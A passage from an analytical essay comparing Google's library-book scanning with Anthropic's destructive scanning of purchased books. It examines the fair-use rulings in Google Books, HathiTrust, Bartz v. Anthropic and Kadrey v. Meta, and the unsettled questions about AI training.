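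Commercial price lists give a wider range. *Cut Apart for AI Training* (SmarterArticles, 2026) puts prices at about ten cents to £1.50 a page, with cut books near the bottom and bound books near the top. Scanning a million books would cost $27 million at ten cents a page and £405 million at £1.50, though the higher rate looks more like the price of a small job on delicate volumes than a bulk rate. The article does not name its author or the price lists, so these figures are less reliable than the others.

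On this evidence, Anthropic's method was not clearly cheaper per book than Google's, because Google did not have to buy the books. Cutting books is cheaper for a company that has to buy them anyway, mostly because it saves labour.

### What cutting destroys and what page-turning requires

When a book is cut up for scanning, its text survives, apart from scanning errors, but much of the other evidence in it is lost. SmarterArticles lists bookplates, owners' signatures, library stamps and the codes booksellers pencil inside the cover, which help historians trace who owned a copy. A scan can preserve an image of a margin note, but text recognition will often garble the handwriting. Bookplates in hardbacks are probably the most likely to be lost, since owners usually paste them inside the front cover and the court order mentions cover scans only for paperbacks.

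How much this matters depends on the copy. A 2021 business monograph in good condition may have no history worth keeping, and other libraries will have the same book. But the Victorian periodical that Colorado lent to Google also looked ordinary, and it had its editors' notes in the margins. A buyer who processes thousands of books a day and checks only their barcodes is unlikely to notice such a volume before cutting it.

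To keep a book whole, the organization scanning it needs cameras that can measure the shape of a page, software to flatten the image, and several times as many operators. It also has to record where each book came from, protect it while it is away, and put it back in the right place. But mistakes are easier to repair. If a page comes out blurred, Google can ask the library for the book again, whereas Anthropic would have to buy another copy.

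## Whether a borrowed book may be scanned: the Google Books and HathiTrust rulings

Google did not have authors' permission to copy the copyrighted books that libraries lent it, so the Library Project depended on fair use. Authors sued in September 2005, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for Google in October 2015. That court hears appeals from the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Before that ruling, a judge refused to approve a settlement, and the same appeals court ruled on what the libraries could do with their own scans.

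### The settlement that failed

The Authors Guild, the largest organization of published authors in the United States, and individual writers brought a class action against Google, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Five large publishers filed a related suit. Google and the plaintiffs began talks in fall 2006 and announced a settlement on 28 October 2008. The libraries were not parties to the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's *Settlement agreement between Google and plaintiffs the Authors Guild*, although Michigan, California and Stanford had pressed for public access to books in the public domain.

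The parties revised the terms in 2009 after hundreds of objections. The Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), its later request for a Supreme Court hearing, reprints the judge's account of the revised terms. Google could keep scanning and could sell subscriptions to the whole database, online access to single books and advertising beside their pages. It would pass on 63 percent of the revenue to authors and publishers. It would also pay owners who claimed the money at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. The $45 million fund for these payments would cover 750,000 books at that minimum, and Google had to add more if claims exceeded the fund.

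Google needed the copyright owner's permission to show a book that was still in print, but it could show and sell an out-of-print book unless the owner told it to stop.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011. He wrote that the suit concerned scanning and short excerpts, but the settlement would have let Google sell entire books, which Google's own lawyer acknowledged the company would not have tried to defend in court. Copyright owners who did nothing would have lost control of their work, and about 6,800 members of the class had already opted out. Google would also have gained a near-monopoly over "orphan" books, whose copyright owners nobody can find, because no competitor had copied books on that scale without permission. Chin thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan books.

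The case went back to the narrower dispute over search and excerpts. Google won, and it never had to pay for the scans, even to authors who would have accepted the money.

Chin allowed the authors to sue as a class in 2012. The appeals court set that decision aside in July 2013 and told him to decide fair use first. It added that there might be some merit in Google's claim that many authors, perhaps most, benefited from the project and did not want the suit. On 14 November 2013, Chin ruled for Google. He found that the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market both strongly favoured fair use, but that the copying of whole books weighed slightly against it.

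### The libraries' own scans

The authors' suit against HathiTrust, the libraries' shared archive, reached the appeals court first. At the time, the archive had about eighty member institutions and more than ten million works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014). The libraries used the scans for search, access for disabled readers, and preservation, and the judges considered each use separately.

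HathiTrust's search showed less than Google's. A search of a copyrighted book gave the page numbers on which a term appeared and how many times it appeared on each, but none of the text (Tushnet, 2014, *Success has many copies*). In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit called a searchable database of this kind "a quintessentially transformative use". The libraries had to copy entire books to build the database, so the amount they copied was not excessive.

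Member libraries could also give the full text to patrons with certified print disabilities, such as blindness or an inability to hold a book. The authors argued that this was not transformative, and the judges agreed, since a blind reader wants the book for the same reason as anyone else. They still held it to be fair use, because access for disabled readers was a valid purpose in itself and publishers earned very little from that market. A library can therefore win on fair use without a transformative purpose, though a company would find it hard to rely on this part of the ruling.

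The court did not decide whether preservation copying was fair, so its ruling sets no precedent for or against it. HathiTrust planned to let a member replace a lost or destroyed book from the scan if the member could not buy another copy at a fair price. According to Justia's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the judges vacated that part of the lower court's judgment and sent it back. The Association of Research Libraries (2014) explains that the lower court first had to determine whether these plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake that entitles someone to sue. Nobody had shown that any of them owned the copyright in a book that a library might need to replace this way.

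The court also did not rule on a plan to give readers the full text of orphan books. The libraries had suspended the plan, and the judges considered a challenge premature.

### The library exception in § 108

Congress wrote a specific copyright exception for libraries, 17 U.S.C. § 108, and the authors who sued relied on its limits in both cases. Under subsection (c), a library may make up to three copies of a published book to replace one that is damaged, deteriorating, lost or stolen, or one in an obsolete format. It must first look for an unused replacement at a fair price, and it may not make a digital replacement available outside its premises. Subsection (g) confines the exception to isolated copying and excludes "systematic reproduction". Scanning millions of books in good condition exceeds these limits.

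In its *Authors Brief in HT Appeal* (2013), the Authors Guild warned of unlimited piracy and lost licensing income, and argued that breaches of § 108 should weigh heavily against fair use. The § 108 argument is reasonable, because if a library may copy its whole collection under fair use, the careful limits in that section seem to have little effect.

But subsection (f)(4) provides that nothing in § 108 affects the right of fair use. The section is therefore a safe harbour, and a library that keeps within its limits does not have to argue about the four factors. A library that goes beyond them has to justify the copying as fair use, as HathiTrust did. The limits still matter for the copies that § 108 was designed for, which are replacements that people will read. Preservation copying produces such replacements, unlike a search index, so it is where fair use and § 108 overlap most. It is also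 the use on which the judges did not rule.

Google could not have used § 108 for itself, because the exception covers libraries and archives that copy without seeking commercial advantage.

### Why copying whole books for search was fair

Judge Pierre Leval wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). The Supreme Court had drawn on a 1990 article by Leval when it adopted the idea of transformative use. Leval began the opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and he limited several of his conclusions to the way Google ran the service at the time.

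In judging the purpose of Google's copying, Leval started from the Supreme Court's 1994 ruling on a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parodist has to imitate a song to mock it, but a musician who takes a tune to save the effort of writing one has a much weaker excuse. A copier therefore needs a reason for taking from that particular work. Google's reason was to provide information about the books themselves. People could find out which of millions of books contained a given term and how often, and could chart how the use of words had changed over centuries.

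Not every change to a work is transformative. A translation, film or e-book alters a novel's form but delivers the same expression, so the author's adaptation right still covers it.

The excerpts, which Google calls snippets, needed their own justification because HathiTrust's search results had shown no text. Leval gave the example of a searcher who wants books on Einstein's theories and finds one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times. If a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat, the searcher can skip the book.

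The Guild objected that Google was a profit-seeking company that used book search to strengthen its hold on web search. Leval accepted that Google profited indirectly, though it showed no advertising to people searching the books and was not paid for its links to booksellers. He held that this profit did not outweigh the service's convincing purpose, given that the service did not replace the books. Newspapers, book reviews and parodies are usually commercial too.

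The nature of the work, one of the fair use factors, made almost no difference. Chin had counted it in Google's favour partly because about 93 percent of the books were non-fiction. Leval disagreed with that reasoning. Although the three plaintiffs' books were factual, he would have reached the same result if they had been novels.

**Amount.** Google copied every page, and Leval found that it had to, because an index of half a book cannot reliably show a searcher that a word is absent. He put more weight on how much of the text the public could see than on how much Google had copied. Chin had found that this factor weighed slightly against Google, but the appeals court held that Google satisfied it.

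**Market.** Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. A student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find 1921 in a snippet and never buy the biography. But the student has taken a fact, and copyright protects only the author's way of expressing it. Lost sales count against fair use when they are significant and come from a copy that competes with the book. Chin had found that Google Books must increase sales, since it helps readers discover books and links to shops. The appeals court did not need that finding, which would have been harder to defend because neither judge cited sales figures.

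### What a searcher could see

The ruling on snippets depended on restrictions that Google had built into the service:

- Google divided an ordinary page into eight strips, each of them one snippet. On a page of 24 lines, a snippet was three lines long.
- A search term brought up at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, or running it from another computer, brought up the same three.
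- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page, and one whole page in every ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines may be all that the reader wants.
- A copyright owner could have a book removed from snippet view by filling in an online form.

The court said about 22 percent of a book was blocked from display, though a strict count gives 17 of every 80 snippets, or 21 percent. In its petition, the Authors Guild complained that Google was making the other 78 percent of each book available for display.

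In practice searchers could reach far less. The authors' lawyers employed researchers who spent weeks searching the plaintiffs' books. They never recovered as much as 16 percent of any one, and what they found was mostly scattered fragments. In a 300-page book, 16 percent is 384 snippets. At three per search, that takes at least 128 searches, and more if any snippets repeat. Since a used copy costs a few dollars, nobody would read a book this way.

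The Second Circuit did not hold that a service may display 16 percent of a book in any form. Leval wrote that a continuous block of that length "would raise a very different question". He also did not set one-eighth of a page, or three snippets, as a legal limit. A service with looser restrictions would need a separate analysis, and if Google had opened its scans to the public, the authors' claim "would be strong".

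### Licensing, hacking and the copies for libraries

The Guild argued that authors should control search of their books as they control translations. It pointed to publishers who licensed previews through Google's Partner Program and Amazon's Search Inside the Book, and to the payments in the failed settlement. Leval answered that those licences let people read substantial portions of a book, and that authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their work. He distinguished an earlier case about telephone ringtones on similar grounds. A ringtone plays the part of a song that people most want to hear, whereas a snippet begins and ends without regard to the quality of the writing.

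He took the argument about hacking more seriously. If Google stored millions of scanned books without adequate security, thefts could destroy the value of authors' copyrights, and that might defeat fair use even though Google's own use was harmless. As part of its defence, Google therefore had to produce evidence that the scans were secure. It showed that it kept them on computers walled off from the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The plaintiffs' security expert had praised Google's resources and engineers, and the plaintiffs could not identify any thefts. They quoted a 2012 filing in which Google warned investors that breaches could happen, but Leval regarded this as a routine legal disclosure.

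His conclusion covered only the evidence before him. A company with weak security, or one that had already suffered a theft, could not rely on it.

The Guild also objected to the scans that Google gave the libraries, which had downloaded at least 2.7 million of them. Each library could download only scans of books that it had submitted itself. Leval reasoned that, under the HathiTrust ruling, a library could lawfully scan its own books to make them searchable. He concluded that it could also hire someone with better equipment to do the scanning, and that Google's role did not make a lawful copy infringing.

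The libraries had also promised in their contracts to obey copyright law and to take precautions against their scans spreading. The University of Michigan, for instance, had agreed with Google to restrict automated access to its scans and try to prevent bulk downloading. Stanford's contract was looser and appeared to let some users download or print up to ten percent of its scans, but Leval interpreted it as allowing this only where copyright law did. If a library broke its promise, authors could sue the library, and also Google if it had known of the infringement or encouraged it. The Guild had no evidence that any library had broken its promise.

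### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 31 December 2015, the Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It mainly argued that a transformative use must create new expression, as a parody does, and that Google had created none. Other appeals courts had taken that view. In 2003, for example, the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a company that had put two-minute clips of Disney films in an online database with links to shops.

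The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people watch a film clip for much the same pleasure as the film, while a few arbitrary lines around a search term do not offer a reader much of the book. But the Guild was right that the appeals courts described the test differently, and a case's outcome could depend on where an author sued.

The Guild also argued that this approach rewards scale: "the more massive the infringement, the more likely it is to be upheld". The argument has some force, because an index of 20 million books is more useful than an index of 20,000, and usefulness helped Google's case. But Google also had to show that its service did not replace the books. The Guild said that Google could have obtained licences, and that Congress could create a licensing scheme if it thought book search valuable. The Guild told the Court that it did not want to shut Google Books down,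 only to make Google pay.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The two decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere need not follow them.

### What part the loan played

Google borrowed the books instead of buying them, and the Guild complained in its petition that Google had "backed up moving vans to the libraries" when it could have bought or licensed them. Leval's analysis of Google's own scans did not depend on how Google had obtained the books. He upheld those scans because of what Google did with them and how little of them it showed, without asking who owned the paper copies or whether Google should have bought them first. On that reasoning, Google would probably have won with the same service if it had bought every volume.

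The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) called Google's partnership with libraries clever because research institutions are more often on the winning side of fair use disputes. The partnership may have helped the project's reputation, but Leval gave Google no credit for its partners' non-profit status. He treated Google's commercial motive as a difference from HathiTrust and explained why that difference did not matter.

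The libraries' ownership of the books did matter. Leval approved Google's making a digital copy of each library's "already owned book". In 2013, Chin had similarly reasoned that the scans would not replace sales because the libraries already had the books. Neither judge had to consider a scan for a library that did not own the book, and Google's system did not provide any.

The Authors Guild called the same exchange a purchase. It argued that Google had used copies of authors' books as "currency" to get access to the originals, and that libraries received digital copies they would otherwise have had to pay for. It cited a Sixth Circuit ruling against a shop that sold students photocopied excerpts from books. The shop could not defend itself by saying that the students might lawfully have made the copies themselves. This was the Guild's best argument about the loan, because Google did get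 something valuable for the scans, and Leval did not work through the four factors for this transfer. But the shop's customers bought the excerpts to read and could have bought licensed copies, while the libraries were to use their scans for searches that the court had already held fair.

The project also increased the number of copies. After each loan, the library and Google each had a scan of the book, and Google kept duplicates on its servers and backup tapes. For each new copy, the court considered what the holder would use it for and whether it might reach the public as a substitute for the book. It did not require anyone to give up or destroy an existing copy in exchange for a new one.

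A borrower who scans a library novel to read it on a screen could not rely on this reasoning, and would still have the text after returning the book. Google scanned genuine library books, so the judges did not have to decide whether using pirated copies would have changed the result.

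## Whether a purchased book may be scanned: the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

Unlike Google, Anthropic owned the books it scanned, but it also had to rely on fair use. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson argued that turning their printed books into digital files infringed copyright even though Anthropic had bought the copies. On 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these scans were fair use, largely because each one replaced a paper copy that no longer existed.

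Alsup ruled on summary judgment, a procedure in which a judge decides an issue without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Because Anthropic had asked for the ruling, he had to accept the authors' version of the facts wherever the evidence was unclear. Even on that version, he found that scanning the purchased books was fair use.

### Judging the scan apart from the training

Anthropic said it had copied the books for a single use, training language models. If Alsup had agreed, the scanning would have been a step toward training and would have shared whatever justification the training had. The authors said there were at least two uses, because Anthropic had first built a permanent library and then trained particular models on selections from it.

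Alsup agreed with the authors, relying on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. That decision requires courts to judge each use of a work separately and to look at what the copier did, regardless of intent. Anthropic had planned to "store everything forever". It had trained on only a fraction of its scanned books, and it kept books after deciding never to train on them again. Its engineers could search the collection and open individual titles. Alsup considered this a general-purpose library, like a university's or a company's, and training was one of several things Anthropic might do with it.

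This finding badly hurt Anthropic's case on the pirated copies, but the company still won on the purchased books. Anthropic had argued that scanning them was reasonably necessary for training. Alsup ruled for it on what he called narrower grounds, holding that converting a printed book into a file to save space and make it searchable was transformative "for that reason alone". His reasoning therefore also covers scans that were never chosen for training.

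### The argument for the format change

Alsup began with the purchase. Under the first-sale rule in § 109(a), Anthropic could keep each paper book in its library for all ordinary uses, or get rid of it. The authors objected only to the change from paper to digital and did not complain that Anthropic had failed to pay for these copies.

He then considered what the change had added. It made the books easier to store and possible to search, and he reasoned that neither quality belongs to the author's creative work. Bulk is a physical property of the object that carries the text, and search yields information about the text. He drew on four precedents:

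- In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their own files, and the courts held that this was not fair use. But the trial judge, Pierre Leval, who later wrote the Google Books opinion, remarked that copying articles onto microfilm to save space might have been transformative. The appeals court made a similar remark about reducing bulk.
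- In the *Sony* Betamax case of 1984, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home and watch them later. It mattered that most of them were not expected to pass the recordings on.
- In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit approved a change from print to digital that revealed information about the books.
- In *Napster*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the defence of a music service that described its copying as a mere change of place. Napster's users had shared millions of extra copies with strangers.

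The *Texaco* remarks fit Anthropic's facts best, because microfilm also replaces paper with something smaller. But they are the weakest as precedent. Nobody in that case had made microfilm, so neither court had to decide whether making it was lawful.

Alsup next compared the number of copies before and after the scan. Anthropic had one paper book before and one digital book after, and there was no evidence that it had shown, shared or sold the file to anyone outside the company. He then went through the copyright owner's exclusive rights. On reproduction, he said the court faced an "unusual situation" in which one copy had entirely replaced another. On adaptation, Anthropic had neither added nor removed content, and the authors had conceded that they were not claiming a breach of that right. On distribution, Anthropic had kept the file in its library.

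The count is accurate only for the library. Anthropic made further copies whenever it trained on a book, and Alsup justified those separately. He did not discuss backups, though a company that stores millions of files would normally keep some.

The authors might have wanted to charge Anthropic more for digital copies than for paper ones, and Alsup assumed they could have if the law had barred the scanning. He answered by citing *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, a 2013 case about a student who resold imported textbooks, in which the Supreme Court said that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The analogy is imperfect because Kirtsaeng resold books he had bought, without copying them.

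### The four factors

Alsup weighed the purchased books and the pirated ones separately on each of the four fair use factors.

| Factor | Purchased books, scanned | Pirated books, kept in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Strongly favours fair use, because the scan saved space and allowed search | Against, because the copies stood in for ones Anthropic could have paid for |
| Nature of the work | Slightly against, because Anthropic had chosen the books for their expression | Against, for the same reason |
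| Amount copied | Favours fair use, because replacing a whole book means copying all of it | Against, because Anthropic had no right to hold any copy |
| Effect on the market | Neutral | Against, because each download displaced a sale |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use |

The reasoning on purchased books is most open to challenge on the market factor. Alsup assumed that without the cheap used books Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from the authors, so on that assumption they lost sales. He still treated the factor as neutral because, he reasoned, the lost sales did not come from anything copyright reserves to authors. But copyright does reserve reproduction to them, and the four factors are supposed to decide whether this reproduction was excused. The argument works only if one already accepts that a replacement copy is harmless.

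The authors also argued that a digital library is easier to leak than a paper one. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic intended to distribute the files or was unable to protect them from outsiders, and said the authors could sue over any copies that did leak. Elsewhere in the order he criticised the library's lack of internal controls and noted that "hundreds of engineers" could make copies from it. This criticism concerned staff, so it doesn't contradict his finding about outsiders. But the Second Circuit had examined security in more detail in Google's case, and a court that followed *Google Books* closely might have asked more of Anthropic.

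The fair use defense failed for the pirated copies because Anthropic had never been entitled to hold them in any format, so there was no lawful copy for a file to replace. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading from a pirate site a book they could have bought, even if they used it for training at once and then deleted it. He did not need to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies as a permanent library. Anthropic had both pirated and bought some of the authors' books, and he held that buying a book later did not undo the earlier infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He sent the claims over the pirated copies to trial.

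### How much depends on destroying the paper

Alsup mentioned Anthropic's destruction of the paper copies three times in his reasoning on the purchased books. On the first fair use factor, he called the format change "even more clearly transformative" than the uses in *Texaco*, *Google Books* and *Sony*, each of which had added at least one copy. On the third factor, he found no surplus copying and noted that Anthropic had destroyed the source copy. In his summary, he gave two reasons together, that Anthropic had destroyed the paper copies and that it had not redistributed the digital files.

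Lawyers have read this in different ways. *From Books to Bots* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats destructive scanning as a key consideration in the ruling. The US Copyright Office's summary of the case attributes the result to storage, search and the absence of distribution, and does not list destruction among the reasons. Both readings have some support in the ruling. When Alsup wrote that conversion was transformative "for that reason alone", he meant that it saved space and enabled search, and did not mention destruction.

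The two are hard to separate, however, because a scan saves space only if the paper copy is discarded. A company that scanned its books and kept the originals could still argue that scanning made them searchable, but it could not rely on Alsup's other justification, saving space, or on his reasoning that each scan replaced a print copy instead of adding one.

Scanning a book without destroying it may still be lawful. Alsup found one set of facts to be fair use, and he was not asked about a buyer who keeps the books. His comparison with earlier cases also suggests that keeping them can be lawful. He cited *Google Books* and *Sony* with approval, and the copier won in both even though the number of copies had increased. If an extra copy ruled out fair use, Google would have lost, because every book it scanned went back to a library that kept it.

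What changes is the argument the buyer has to make. Someone who keeps both the paper and the scan cannot say that one replaced the other, and has to justify the second copy by what it is for. Three cases show the range:

- The buyer keeps the paper and uses the scan only as a search index. *Google Books* and *HathiTrust* support this directly.
- The buyer keeps the paper and uses the scan only to train a model. Alsup observed that the copies in the Google litigation had each gone straight into a further fair use, and a developer could argue that its scans did the same. He did not rule on this, and it would depend on the training itself being fair.
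- The buyer keeps the paper and also lets staff read the scan. One purchase would then serve two readers at once, much as the photocopies did in *Texaco*, and this is the weakest position.

Destroying the originals is therefore safer for a developer under this ruling, though the ruling does not require it. The Internet Archive's *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025) praised the format-change holding but warned that the weight Alsup gave to destruction could be harmful if courts applied it broadly to libraries and archives. An archive exists to keep originals, so it could not follow a rule that required destroying them.

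Destroying the paper books would not by itself bring a buyer under the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic. Anthropic also kept its scans inside the company, and the ruling would not cover a buyer who pulped its books and then lent out the scans.

Alsup did not consider a buyer who scans a book and then sells or donates the paper copy, which would leave two complete copies with different owners. He also refused to rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training. He wrote that Anthropic had disclosed too little about them and was not entitled to an order "blessing all copying" it had ever done.

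### The objections

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, criticized the ruling in August 2026 in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction*. It accepted that the first-sale rule lets a buyer destroy a book, but objected that the rule does not extend to reproduction, so destroying the original cannot excuse the copy. The objection is correct, but Alsup used first sale only to show that Anthropic could lawfully hold a copy of each book, not to excuse the scan. He then asked under fair use whether it mattered that the copy was now digital.

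The more serious objection is that other courts had already rejected the idea that a replacement copy is harmless. Both the Alliance and the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* rely on two Second Circuit decisions that Alsup did not mention.

One is *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*, about a marketplace for second-hand music files. ReDigi's system removed the seller's file as it created the buyer's, so the number of copies stayed the same, but ReDigi still lost. The other is *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, decided in 2024. The Internet Archive scanned printed books, kept the originals, and lent the scans online for free, lending no more copies at a time than it owned on paper. The Second Circuit held that this was not fair use. According to a passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Internet Archive's Book Lending May Be Coming to an End*, the scans served "the same exact purpose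 as the originals".

The best reply is that both services passed copies to the public, whereas Anthropic did not distribute its files. Alsup distinguished *Napster* on this ground. The Alliance's other cases also involved services that gave the public access to copied works. VidAngel copied films from discs and streamed edited versions to customers, and MP3.com copied CDs so that customers could listen to them online. The Alliance lists MP3.com among Ninth Circuit cases, but a New York trial court decided it.

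That reply does not fully answer *ReDigi*. Keeping the number of copies constant did not make the copying fair in that case, and the harm was that people bought used files when they would otherwise have bought new ones. Alsup similarly assumed that Anthropic would otherwise have bought new digital books. The remaining difference is that ReDigi ran a resale market, while Anthropic was a single buyer changing the format of its own copies. That difference is real, but narrower than Alsup's reasoning about replacement suggests.

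Judge Alsup also did not discuss a difficulty raised by § 108, which lets libraries make replacement copies only under strict conditions. Anthropic replaced millions of usable books without meeting any of those conditions. This does not make the ruling wrong, because § 108 does not affect fair use, but it is odd that a company has an easier route to a digital replacement than the libraries for which Congress wrote the exception.

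The Authors Guild also argues that Alsup misunderstood how publishing works. Authors sell print, electronic and audio rights separately, which the Guild says the 1976 Copyright Act was meant to encourage, so someone who buys a paperback has not paid for an e-book. The Guild adds that Alsup heard the motion before the parties had finished gathering evidence, especially about harm to the value of the authors' works. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* reports the Guild's objection that human readers do not make digital copies of every book and store them forever for commercial purposes.

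Defenders answer that the right to sell electronic editions does not include a right to stop owners from changing the form of copies they have already bought. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* welcomed the judge's refusal to find infringement just because publishers might have wanted a higher price for digital copies. This argument is persuasive for a reader who scans a shelf of books, but less so for a company that acquires a digital library of millions of titles at second-hand prices, because the company displaces far more sales and the market factor requires courts to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

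*Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) cites Edward Lee's complaint that requiring AI companies to buy and scan books favours rich companies over startups and university researchers. Alsup did not say that companies had to buy books, and he mentioned library loans as an alternative. A university laboratory may find a partner library, but a startup would struggle to borrow millions of volumes, so Lee's point matters in practice.

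Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, disagrees with dividing up the uses. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), written for a pending case against OpenAI, he argues that getting books from unsavoury sources is not a distinct use and belongs under market harm. He is writing about piracy, but the same approach would change the treatment of purchased books. A court would judge a scan made for training as part of the training, and would not need to ask whether the paper had been destroyed. But scans that developers never used for training would lose the independent protection Alsup gave them.

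### The ruling's authority since 2025

A district court's ruling binds only the parties to the case, so other judges, even in Alsup's own district, may find him persuasive but need not follow him. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* and took a different view of pirated sources. According to Bruni, Chhabria did not consider it decisive whether Meta had obtained the books unlawfully. That case was about downloaded books, so Chhabria did not decide whether paper books may be scanned.

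The Authors Guild had "no doubt" that an appeals court would reverse Alsup. Anthropic and the authors settled, and no appeals court reviewed the format-change holding. No later court appears to have adopted or rejected it. The Copyright Alliance, which had good reason to cite a rejection, calls the holding an outlier among more than 130 cases about AI training but names no court that has declined to follow it.

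In September 2026 the Third Circuit gave the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used editorial summaries from the Westlaw legal database to build a competing search tool. Ross had not bought and scanned books, so the decision does not address the format change from print to digital.

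AI developers have relied on the holding more than judges have. In a Law360 report, the copyright lawyer Irene Lee said that the opinion gave AI companies a blueprint for staying within fair use. The Copyright Alliance says that many have since copied Anthropic's method. But another court could reject the holding, and it would be hard to defend in New York. Trial judges there must follow *Google Books*, which allows scanning for search, but also *ReDigi* and *Hachette*, which Alsup left out.

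In October 2026, summary judgment motions were pending in the copyright suits against OpenAI, and the Copyright Alliance filed a brief arguing that OpenAI was wrong to rely on *Bartz*. Those suits are mainly about training, so the court may rule on whether a library scan is a separate use without deciding whether a buyer may replace a paper book with a digital file.

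## Whether the scans may be used to train AI models

A developer needs a defence for the copies it makes for training as well as for the scan, and American developers have relied on fair use. As of early November 2026, courts had not settled whether fair use covers training, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In June 2025 two judges of the same California court ruled for AI developers, for partly conflicting reasons, and in September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a developer. None of these cases involved borrowed library books.

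### The training ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training copies were fair use, whether the company had bought the books or downloaded them from pirate sites. The source mattered only for the copies Anthropic kept in its library. On this reasoning, training on a borrowed book would be as fair as training on a purchased one, and any difference would be in whether the scan was lawful.

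In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup described training as mapping the statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that the finished model could answer new prompts with new text. He called this purpose "quintessentially transformative".

The authors argued that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse permission for it. Alsup thought the comparison helped Anthropic, because readers may have to pay to get a book but do not pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also said that Anthropic had wanted their books for the quality of the writing, which copyright protects, and not just for the facts. He accepted that, but Claude had not passed any author's protected expression on to the public.

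Alsup gave more credit to their argument about the amount copied. Anthropic had copied whole books, and it could have trained on other books or on none. But he answered that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. A model needs billions of words, and even a training mix mostly of other texts would need hundreds of thousands of books, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other.

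The authors predicted that an explosion of competing works would harm the market for their books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing works, and said copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it.

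The ruling did not decide whether infringing output would be lawful, because the authors never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of their work. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the books almost word for word, but Anthropic used software to filter out infringing text before it reached the public. He compared these filters to Google's restrictions on snippets. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

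A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot easily rely on this part of the reasoning, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, to produce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel.

### Market harm in Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Chhabria, who ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, agreed that training was highly transformative but thought Alsup had given too little weight to market harm. In Chhabria's view, teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

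Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm authors:

- **The model might reproduce their books.** The evidence did not support this, because Meta's models would not produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.
- **Authors might lose licence fees for training.** He rejected this as circular. A developer whose use is fair owes no fee, so a court cannot count the missing fee as proof that the use is unfair.
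- **The model might flood the market with competing works.** Lawyers call this "market dilution". Chhabria thought it could decide a case, and wrote that no other use "has anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works".

Judge Chhabria believed that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won because the authors offered almost no evidence of market dilution, and he had to decide on the evidence the parties presented, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains.

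The two judges disagree about whether the market factor covers harm from lawful works. A romance novel written by a model might not contain a sentence from any existing book, and nobody owns the romance genre, so competing novelists could not sue over the novel itself. Alsup therefore did not count the harm to their sales. Chhabria would count it, because in his view the market factor concerns the effects of the copying, and the copying made the model good at writing romance novels.

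Sag, who is neutral in the pending OpenAI litigation, argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harms of this kind. The objection is serious, because removing one novel from a training set of hundreds of thousands of books would probably not change the model or that novelist's sales. But the market factor also covers the harm that would follow if the use became widespread, so a court can look beyond a single book. Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as harm in appropriate circumstances.

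The dispute over market dilution matters more to a scanning project than whether it borrows or buys the books. A model learns to write equally well from a purchased novel or a borrowed one, so if a court accepts a dilution claim, having bought the books will not defeat it.

### The Copyright Office's view of where copies come from

The U.S. Copyright Office published its report on AI training in May 2025, before either ruling. The report does not bind judges, though they may find it persuasive. The Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to, depending on factors including whether the material was acquired unlawfully, how the model works and is deployed, and how the use affects markets.

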